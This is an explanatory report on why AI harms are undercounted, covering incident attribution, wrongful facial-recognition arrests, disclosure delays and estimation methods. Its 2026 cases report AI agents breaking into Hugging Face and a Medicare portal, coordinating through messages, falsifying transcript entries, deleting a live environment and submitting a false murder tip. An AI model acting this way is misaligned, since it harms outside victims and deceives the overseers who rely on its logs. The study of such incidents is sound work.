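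The AI Incident Database lists the strike as Incident 1492 and describes the targeting system more cautiously, as "reportedly implicated". That wording fits the evidence better, but the strike would still count as one full incident in a chart of AI incidents per year.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, had been involved in a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Citing people familiar with the matter, the newspaper said that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system in December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

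Amazon said in a published rebuttal that the cause was user error, not AI. It said the access controls on an engineer's role were misconfigured, which gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. According to Amazon, the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region of mainland China. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or through manual action. It denied the newspaper's claim that a second outage had affected AWS.

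The two accounts agree on more than the public argument suggests, since Amazon did not deny that Kiro was involved and the newspaper's account does not rule out a permissions error. Somebody gave Kiro, or the engineer using it, too much access, and Kiro used that access to make the deletion, so it was a contributing cause but not the only one.

It is harder to tell whether the outage would have happened without Kiro. That depends on how likely an engineer with the same permissions and task would have been to delete a live environment. If one engineer in 1,000 would do this, compared with one agent run in 50, using the agent made the outage 20 times as likely. Amazon argued that a person could have made the same change, which shows only that the outage was possible without AI. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper published rates for engineers and agents.

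Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to prefer "user error", but it had also seen the logs and the configuration, which the newspaper's readers had not. After the incident, the company required a second person to review changes to live systems, which is sensible whether a person or an agent makes them. The outage would probably not have been a serious incident under the EU definition, because losing a spending tool for some hours is not a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

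### Why "human error" absorbs failures of the system

When a person must approve every action an AI system takes, that person can be blamed for every harm. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they only partly controlled. This can happen even if everyone describes the events honestly.

One reason is that human approval may be nominal. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. At Minab, according to The New Indian Express, planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. One team working around the clock for three days, one target at a time, would have had just over four minutes for each. The number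 of teams is not public, so the real time could have been much longer.

Adding reviewers helps less if they all rely on the same record. Suppose each of five reviewers has an 80% chance of noticing that a target is wrongly labelled. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all five miss the error is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all trust the same database entry, they will tend to miss the same errors, and that chance could be close to 1 in 5. At Minab, intelligence staff, image specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target, and confidence that the site was military remained high throughout.

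Automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's output, also makes approval less useful. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not warn them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the second effect on students in a simulated flight task. When a generally reliable computer aid failed to announce an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time. Students without the aid missed the same events 3% of the time, although both groups had working instruments that showed the events.

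The participants were students in a laboratory, so the figures do not apply directly to trained officers. But the effect matches the reports that staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Each student who missed an event made a human error, yet the large difference between the groups arose because only one group had the aid. If the only cause recorded is "human error", a reader will probably conclude that the users need to be better trained or replaced, even though other people in the same position would often make the same mistake.

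Contracts and statements of responsibility can have a similar effect. A supplier may disclaim responsibility for the customer's data and require the customer to check the output. That may be a fair way to divide liability, but it doesn't show what caused a particular harm. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former head of intelligence at Central Command, said of lethal strikes that a commander would ultimately be held responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". This is a good principle of command, but if people counting AI harms used it to assign causes, they could never attribute a harm to a military AI system.

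"Bad data" is just as ambiguous, because it can mean the data a program was trained on or the data it is given later. In 2021 a US Air Force general said that an experimental targeting program had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. He said this was not the algorithm's fault, because the developers had given it the wrong training data. But a program learns what to do from its training data, so wrong training data is a defect in the program. An outdated entry that a customer feeds into a working program is a different problem, and calling both "bad data" would excuse a supplier that trained its software badly.

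### What blaming the AI can hide

Wrongly blaming the AI system is also a serious risk. After the Minab strike, many critics suspected Claude or Maven before much was known about the targeting process. If the official explanation had blamed only those systems, attention might have moved away from decisions that people made before the war and could have changed.

The military had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and the team did not review the Minab site before the strike. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reported long-standing deficiencies in the targeting database. The military also had an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command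 has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting as a career had withered over two decades of counterterrorism.

What is blamed for a harm influences the remedy. If the AI is blamed, the obvious remedy is to improve or restrict the software. Palantir's new checking tools might well catch some outdated entries, but they would be less useful if the evidence that an entry was outdated remained in a system that Maven could not read. Restricting the software could remove a useful check if Albergotti is right that a machine could have found the school's public listings.

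The argument over what caused a harm can mislead even when both sides are right, because several failures can precede the same strike. An analyst's note can go unread, a commander can order an attack too quickly, and staff can trust software too much.

### Recording every contributing cause

The keeper of an incident record could avoid choosing between these explanations by listing every cause that contributed. For each one, the record should describe what happened, how good the evidence is, and whether the harm would probably have occurred without it. Legal and moral responsibility belong in a separate entry, because a person can be responsible for a failure that many things caused. On present evidence, an entry for Minab might look like this:

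| Contributing cause | Would correcting it alone have prevented the strike? |
|---|---|
| The database listed the school as a military site | Very probably |
| The 2019 note was in an unconnected system | Probably, if someone had acted on it |
| The opening assault left little time for checks | Possibly |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Possibly |
| Staff relied on Maven to flag old intelligence | Possibly; Maven's role is disputed |

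All five rows are based on press accounts of an unpublished investigation, so its release could change them. The answers in the second column are judgements. Two careful investigators could disagree about them, but they would be disagreeing about a specific question, such as whether a specialist would have noticed the playground in the satellite images.

Almost anything contributes to a harm. The missile's fuel and the office's electricity were necessary too, and most organisations now use some AI, so a loose rule could count nearly every workplace accident as an AI incident. The list should therefore include only things that somebody could reasonably have done differently, where doing so would have made the harm less likely or less severe. An AI program that corrected the spelling in a strike order would not qualify. A reporting rule can also leave out cause altogether, as American regulators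 do when they require reports of crashes in which driving software was active within 30 seconds of impact, whether or not it contributed.

Adding up the deaths attributed to each cause in such records can count the same death more than once. If correcting any one of the five failures would have saved all 156 people in the prosecutor's count, each failure accounts for 156 deaths, and the sum is 780 even though only 156 people died. The deaths to which AI contributed are a subset of the actual total. Such records also let a researcher who prefers the but-for test select the cases that pass it, which is impossible if they contain only the words "human error" or "AI failure".

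## What happens to the count when records are missing or withheld?

An incident record can list every contributing cause only if somebody wrote the causes down. When American police arrest someone after a facial recognition match, they often leave the match out of their report. AI companies, by contrast, log nearly everything their agents do but may not read the logs for months. When a company finds an incident, it usually decides for itself what to publish and when.

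### Arrests that don't mention the match

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his driving licence photograph. Williams learned about the match because detectives showed him the still and one remarked that the computer must have got it wrong.

Robert Williams's wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match was the first such case to become public in the United States, but police had already arrested Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Michael Oliver in Detroit after false matches in 2019. The press learned of both only after Williams came forward. By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight people whom American police wrongly arrested after a match. Other cases have emerged since, including that of Trevis Williams, whom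 New York police held for two days in April 2025 although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim described.

The real number is almost certainly higher, because many people never learn that software identified them. In October 2024 the Washington Post reported on more than 1,000 investigations in which police in 15 states had used facial recognition. Officers routinely failed to tell defendants they had used it. Their reports often said they had identified the suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer. Miami police made at least 186 arrests after such searches over four years, and told only about one in 16 of the people they arrested about the searches.

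Court papers can be just as uninformative. In 2022 police in Georgia jailed Randal Reid for almost a week over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The detective who obtained the warrant cited a "credible source" and did not mention facial recognition.

A witness's identification can also replace the software's match in the record. After a match, detectives often put the person's photograph in a line-up. The software looks for faces that resemble the suspect's, so a witness may make the same mistake it did. The file will then contain an eyewitness identification, and if the man proves innocent, the error will look like the witness's. In Robert Williams's case, a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video picked out his photograph.

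Police departments that omit a facial recognition match from their reports generally argue that the match is only a lead, like an anonymous tip, and that the arrest rests on evidence they found afterwards. That is reasonable if they did find such evidence, but the Washington Post reported in 2025 that 15 departments had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that a defendant was entitled to details of the software that had identified him, but a defendant who doesn't know there was a match is unlikely to ask for them.

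A wrongful arrest enters the count only if the arrested person discovers the software's match, establishes his innocence and tells a lawyer or a reporter. If each of these happened half the time, an invented figure, the count would include one wrongful arrest in eight. The chance of discovering the match is probably higher than half for an innocent person who fights the charge, and lower for one who pleads guilty to a minor offence to get out of jail. Nobody knows how many arrests followed a correct match, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the known cases. The same missing records prevent the police from showing how often the software led them to the right person.

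### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had records of related behaviour going back to May. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission |
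| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace the activity to a test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have gained control of an internal system and take it offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
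| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its part public |

Hugging Face had therefore announced the breach three days before OpenAI detected the activity behind it. On 5 July the staff who responded to the alert had much of the evidence, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand that agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The analyst's note about the school in Minab also existed for years without reaching the people who needed it.

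### Six days with the transcripts

OpenAI then invited three researchers from METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI systems) and Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation) to examine part of the record. They spent six days at the company over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about what they could and could not see.

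For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in. This selection has the same bias as benefit appeals. It contains the agents that probably joined in, so it cannot show how many others saw the plan and stayed out. The researchers pointed this out, and OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for any agent that had used the main message board. With the overlap removed, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files.

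To estimate how much was still missing, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that had written it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if they had traced every message in it, up to 3% of all messages could still be untraceable (by the rule of three, at 95% confidence). Many transcripts also had gaps, so the researchers put the share of activity they actually held at a little over 90%.

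Reading the transcripts was harder than obtaining them. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens, and more than 30 working years to read 1,300 of them. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the break-in. These agents made mistakes, and one overlooked a large amount of data for some time before anyone noticed. METR saw no sign that the agents had lied about what they found, but could not rule it out.

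The agents under investigation had also deliberately falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a skilful one might leave no trace in the transcript. The researchers could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they had no direct access to data from the company's infrastructure.

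The researchers' agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the events in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the extent of the security breach, the safeguards, and OpenAI's handling of the incident. The researchers were also not to assess whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face. The report is therefore strong evidence about one week and one victim, but it can't establish how many victims there were.

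METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR says none of the removed material was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR stands by its findings but admits it considered the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

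### Eighty-three days to an email

The Medicare case began before the Hugging Face breach and became public two months after it. On 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

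By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the access, which it found in a review of past activity covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there read the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

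Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports his complaint that there had been no notification until 10 September. He also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion. If OpenAI had not reviewed its logs, the incident might never have been counted.

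The harm seems to have been slight. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the company said the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names. The Australian government began a forensic investigation to check what had happened.

The early public account also left out a near miss. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that in September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said OpenAI's contacts with three other government websites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the same institute just before turning to Medicare. Marles may have been right that the agent obtained only public information, but a record of near misses should include the failed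 attempt.

### 141,006 test runs and a false tip

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own logs. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's figures. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six involved in the three incidents, or about one in 23,500. The earliest was in April. According to the news site The State of AI, two of the three organisations had not noticed the access.

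Anthropic already had all the evidence, but if someone had asked it in early July how many such incidents it knew of, it would presumably have said "none". A zero from a company that has not searched its logs gives almost no information about how many incidents occurred. Anthropic deserves credit for searching and for publishing the number of runs, because the count of six would be impossible to interpret without the number of runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported from its own tests on 4 August.

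The search covered cybersecurity tests, but Claude also acted on the internet in other kinds of test. On 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the form for tips, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms, as The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports.

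Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes the police calling the delay "unacceptable". The police had held a copy of the tip since July. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that officers found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

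The police seem to have had no way of knowing that software had written the tip, since it appeared to come from a possible witness. If the spam filter had let it through and a detective had questioned an innocent man because of it, the police would probably have blamed an unreliable member of the public in their file. Anthropic said that this and the other incidents it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". In Philadelphia, the impact was minimal because the spam filter caught the tip, and officials did not explain why it did.

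The dates show where the time went in the three cases that have a full timeline:

| Incident | Began | Company found it | Days to find | Company told those affected | Further days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 8 | 20 July | 1 |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 | 10 September | At least 29 |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 | 7 October | 9 |

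In Philadelphia, 72 of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew anything had happened. A prompt notification rule would have shortened the wait by nine days at most, while checking the logs weekly might have shortened it by two months. In Australia, a notification rule would have made more difference.

### The median of 70 days

Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI agents, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which an agent did something harmful that its operator had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the ledger contained 59 incidents as of 30 October, all from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from the agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days.

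That median combines the time a company took to notice an incident with the time it took to announce it. The Philadelphia tip took 83 days and the Medicare breach 97, although Anthropic published within two weeks of discovering its incident and OpenAI did not. A company that searches its old logs thoroughly will also look slower on this measure than one that never searches, because old incidents have long delays and undiscovered ones are not counted.

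The 70-day figure is probably an underestimate, too. Suppose ten incidents happen on the same day, and companies disclose five of them after 40 days and the other five after 200. The median delay is 120 days, but a ledger compiled on day 60 would contain only the first five and give a median of 40. Similarly, an incident from September could enter Manifold's ledger by 30 October only if the company disclosed it within about two months. The ledger's count for the latest months is likely to be too low, so a plot of its incidents by month may show a false improvement.

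Manifold has a commercial interest in making agents look dangerous, but its sources are public, so a sceptic can check the entries against the companies' announcements.

Only 24% of those announcements fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Manifold also found that companies had not fully revealed 92% of the core details of the agents' set-ups, such as their instructions and reasoning settings. Outsiders can count incidents from these announcements, but they can rarely check a company's explanation. They also can't tell whether two companies' incidents involved the same fault, and they can't calculate a rate without the number of runs.

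### What companies tell investors

Legally required company disclosures may not be a dependable record of AI harms. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must regularly disclose their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability for misleading statements. Chincholikar and Chawla examined filings that companies made after AI incidents and found that the filings rarely mentioned the specific incident.

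*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) drew on 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. The study applied a more lenient test to these filings by checking whether they named the type of risk, such as discrimination or a security flaw, even if they did not mention the incident.

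| When the filings named the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Language models did most of the classifying, but they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. The share in the bottom row depends somewhat on how finely one divides the risks. It falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts.

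Companies have to disclose a harm to outsiders only if it could matter financially to investors, and most individual incidents are too small for that, so these omissions are not evidence that companies broke the law. The filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, which tend to cost the company money, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to news media or elections. One incident whose risk type the filings did not cover was a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

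Anyone who counted AI harms from securities filings would therefore miss nearly all of them and get a distorted idea of which kinds occur. Allmendinger and colleagues also started from incidents that were already public. Incidents that companies kept secret and no journalist found are in neither the filings nor the databases, so the share of all incidents that companies disclose is probably below 2%.

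### "Tens of thousands" of incidents

The largest figure in circulation comes from the American news site Axios, which reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents" in which agents had behaved problematically. Axios also reported that companies had not disclosed many of them. Digital Trends, which relays the report, notes that Axios cited unnamed sources and that some of the incidents were routine internal tests, in which staff deliberately provoke a model into misbehaving.

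The total is plausible, given that OpenAI alone was searching billions of runs. But it counts an agent that tried to get past a restriction in a laboratory the same way as one that broke into a real website. If there were 30,000 incidents and one in 100 affected an outsider, there would be 300 such cases, five times as many as in Manifold's ledger. If one in 10,000 did, there would be three, fewer than companies have already admitted. Until the companies say how many incidents fall into each group, the figure cannot be used as a count of harms. It suggests, though, that they hold a large record of near misses that nobody outside the companies has seen.

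### Reasons for waiting

Companies have good reasons to delay publication. If an agent has found a security flaw, announcing it before the software's maker has fixed it could help criminals exploit it. OpenAI's agents had exploited one such flaw, and on 6 July the company reported it privately to the software's developer, which is normal practice in computer security.

Early accounts can also be wrong. METR's researchers substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit, and a draft chart had left out much of the data. If they had published after the two days they originally planned, the report would have been less accurate and based on 285 selected transcripts.

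Disclosure can also expose third parties. METR withheld some search terms because they named outside services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident. Anthropic did not name a second government website that Claude had sent forms to. The Philadelphia police did not say which murder the false tip concerned, which may have spared the victim's family some distress. Jack Nelson, a security executive at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that protecting customers may mean contacting a product's users before telling the public.

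These are good reasons to withhold details, sometimes for months, but weaker reasons to withhold the date and the fact that an incident happened, which are all a count needs. A company could announce that an agent had entered a government system in June without naming the system or the flaw. Even that might occasionally prompt attackers to look for the flaw, and a company may need time to confirm that the incident happened.

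None of this justifies a long delay in telling the victim, who may need to fix a flaw and is best placed to check the company's account. OpenAI informed Hugging Face a day after detecting suspicious activity, when its investigation had barely begun. OpenAI took at least 29 days to inform Australia about an intrusion that its security team had already written up.

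## How large is the undercount, and can it be estimated?

Nobody has a credible figure for the total harm that AI systems do, so nobody can say what share of it has been recorded. But researchers can estimate the unrecorded share for some kinds of harm, and for others they can identify what evidence is missing.

### Six filters

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a harm must pass to appear in a public incident database. Suppose each filter lets through 70% of the harms that reach it, an invented figure:

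| Filter | What has to happen | Remaining from 1,000 harms |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is visible to somebody | 700 |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | 490 |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and the record survives | 343 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 240 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 168 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition of an incident | 118 |

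The database would list about 12% of the harms, even though each filter removed less than a third of those that reached it. This result depends heavily on the assumed pass rate. If each filter passed 90%, the database would list 53% of harms, and if each passed 50%, it would list 1.6%. A single filter can also remove more harms than the others combined. In Miami, police told only about one in 16 suspects that they had used facial recognition, so nondisclosure alone could keep most wrongful arrests out of the database.

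According to Mengesha and colleagues, the harms most likely to get through the filters and be listed are sudden, dramatic and plainly due to AI, with vocal, well-resourced, English-speaking victims. Their examples are a chatbot's shocking reply that spreads on social media and a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. Algorithmic bias that ends up in court has a moderate chance of being listed. At the other extreme, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country might penalise people from certain postcodes. This harm is likely to go unlisted if no victim can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

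Listed harms are therefore not a random sample of all harms. Even if we knew that databases contained 12% of the total, multiplying every category by eight would overestimate the number of deaths that made headlines and still miss most unfair loan refusals.

### Two lists of the same harms

Ecologists use capture-recapture to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. With two lists of harms, the estimated total is

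N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of events on both.

Suppose one list has 300 events, another has 200, and 60 are on both. The first list contains 60 of the second list's 200 events, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all events, the total is 300 / 0.3, or 1,000. The two lists together contain 440 different events (300 + 200 − 60), so 560 are on neither. The 95% confidence interval for the total, which accounts only for chance, is roughly 800 to 1,200.

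The method assumes that being on one list does not make an event more or less likely to be on the other. That is a poor assumption for the two best-known collections of AI incidents. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them. The OECD's monitor uses software to sort news coverage. Mengesha and colleagues believe the two probably share many sources.

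The estimate will be too low if both databases depend on the same news coverage. Suppose there are 2,000 harms and the press covers 500 of them. One database records 300 of those 500 and the other records 200, each at random. They will share about 120 harms, so the formula will give 300 × 200 / 120, or 500. That is a good estimate of the harms in the news, but it leaves out the other 1,500.

Missed matches have the opposite effect on the estimate. If the analyst missed 20 of the 60 shared events in the first example, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. Missed matches are likely with AI incidents, because the two databases define an incident differently and may describe the same event under different headings. The OECD monitor also processes articles in a four-day window, so a follow-up story published weeks later can become a separate incident.

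The lists also differ greatly in size. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,331 incidents involving children after removing duplicates. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC (a manually edited collection) and 47 from the AI Incident Database. A researcher who used only the AI Incident Database would have concluded that such incidents were fairly rare.

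Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 epidemiology paper on the method but do not use it. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected some of the data such an estimate would need for *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source for incidents involving AI agents and found 602 candidates, which came to 487 records after they merged duplicates. But they warn that the duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events were never disclosed or found, because the sources overlap and are not random samples.

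A second list would be more useful if it came from somewhere reporters rarely look, such as insurance claims or complaints to a regulator. Even then, the method could not count harms that had no chance of reaching either list. For example, a man who pleads guilty without learning that software identified him will not complain about the software.

### Searching for harms instead of waiting for reports

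Medicine has the best evidence of how much voluntary reporting misses. Classen and colleagues (2011) compared three ways of finding adverse events, or harm caused by medical care, in 795 patient records from three American hospitals. One was the "trigger tool", in which reviewers check each record for clues, such as an antidote to an overdose or an unplanned return to surgery, and then investigate whether the patient was harmed.

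| Method | Adverse events found |
|---|---|
| Trigger tool | 354 |
| Automated indicators based on hospital discharge data | 35 |
| Voluntary reports by staff | 4 |

In hospitals with established safety programmes, the trigger tool found almost 90 times as many events as voluntary reports did. Not all of these roughly 350 events were serious or preventable, so the ratio is not evidence that staff hid mistakes. But a hospital that relied on voluntary reports alone would learn very little about harm to its patients.

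Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of drug side effects reported with the number that occurred. In the median study, 94% went unreported, so about 17 side effects occurred for every one on record. In the middle half of the results, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, or about 6 to 50 side effects for each report. Serious reactions to particular drugs were reported somewhat more often, but a median of 85% still went unreported.

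Multiplying the number of known AI incidents by 17 would be a mistake, because the right multiplier varies about ninefold within the middle half of the drug studies alone. It could also be higher for AI harms than for drug reactions, because someone refused a loan may not know that software was involved, whereas doctors know which drugs their patients take. Or it could be lower, because journalists and regulators are far more likely to notice a fatal robotaxi crash than a rash caused by a drug.

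The hospital study's method applies to AI systems better than its numbers do. A company that keeps logs of its agents' actions can search them for clues, much as the reviewers searched patient records. Anthropic found its three break-ins this way. The method cannot find errors that were never recorded, such as when a police report omits a face match.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate the number of victims of AI-related fraud from the number of complaints, and show how much the result depends on which complaints are attributed to AI. They cite research based on surveys between 2005 and 2017, which found that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud in the United States complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. That implies about 20 victims for each complaint. In 2025 the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned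 AI, which would mean 88,000 victims. But it also received about 62,000 complaints about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that it associates with AI-generated media, which would mean 1.24 million. The estimates differ by a factor of 14 because nobody knows how many of the 62,000 complaints involved a scammer who used AI.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X, which most databases ignore, for "scheming-related" incidents. In these, an AI system acted against the wishes of its user or developer, hid what it was doing, or both. They collected about 3.4 million posts that included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A language model discarded all but 183,420, and a more capable one scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. The 895 posts that scored five or more described 698 separate incidents between October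 2025 and March 2026.

The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the 698 cases. That fraction is not a reliable estimate of the database's coverage of such behaviour because the cases are not a random sample. People who post screenshots of misbehaving software tend to be technically skilled and free of confidentiality rules. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data indicate, but that outsiders cannot determine how much higher without AI developers' internal data.

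The incident counts also do not measure how often AI systems misbehave per conversation or task. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 during the study, while posts that passed the first screening rose by only 70%, which makes it less likely that the increase came from more online discussion alone. But companies released many new agents in those months, so the systems could have misbehaved more often, or people could have used them more.

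### Estimating harm and exposure separately

If reported harms double, systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more of the failures, or deployment may have doubled. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that one cannot tell from incident counts which explanation is right without a measure of exposure. The argument is sound, though Santoro is not a disinterested judge of the problem's importance, since he became aware of it while advising a project that aims to provide such a measure.

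Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare the trends. The analyst begins with a question in a fixed format: how many harmful events occur per period among these subjects, given this opportunity for harm? Their main example concerns conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The analyst asks in how many of these conversations per calendar year the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

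The analyst then uses the best evidence available, in four tiers:

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | A direct count from an authoritative source |
| 2 | An estimate that combines several partial sources |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | None good enough, so the analyst declines to estimate |

An estimate of the undercount is only as trustworthy as the weakest estimate behind it. An analyst should decline to give one if the experts cannot agree, or if the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom.

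No complete count of the chatbot conversations exists, so the example uses tier 2. OpenAI has reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues combined this share with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots and with OpenAI's test results on how often its models respond badly:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
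|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, the number of harmful responses rose by about two-thirds while the rate per conversation fell by almost half. After allowing for uncertainty in each estimate, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that exposure grew while the rate fell at 59%, and the probability that both grew at 10%. In the remaining cases, the trends were too close to flat to classify.

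The estimate of 4 million is probably too high. OpenAI measured the rate of bad responses in conversations it had chosen because they were challenging, and the estimate applies that rate to every conversation of this kind, including those with other companies' chatbots. The estimate also counts bad responses rather than injuries. Mengesha and colleagues found only three individual cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm for 2025 in the OECD monitor, but the gap between three and 4 million does not measure how many deaths went uncounted.

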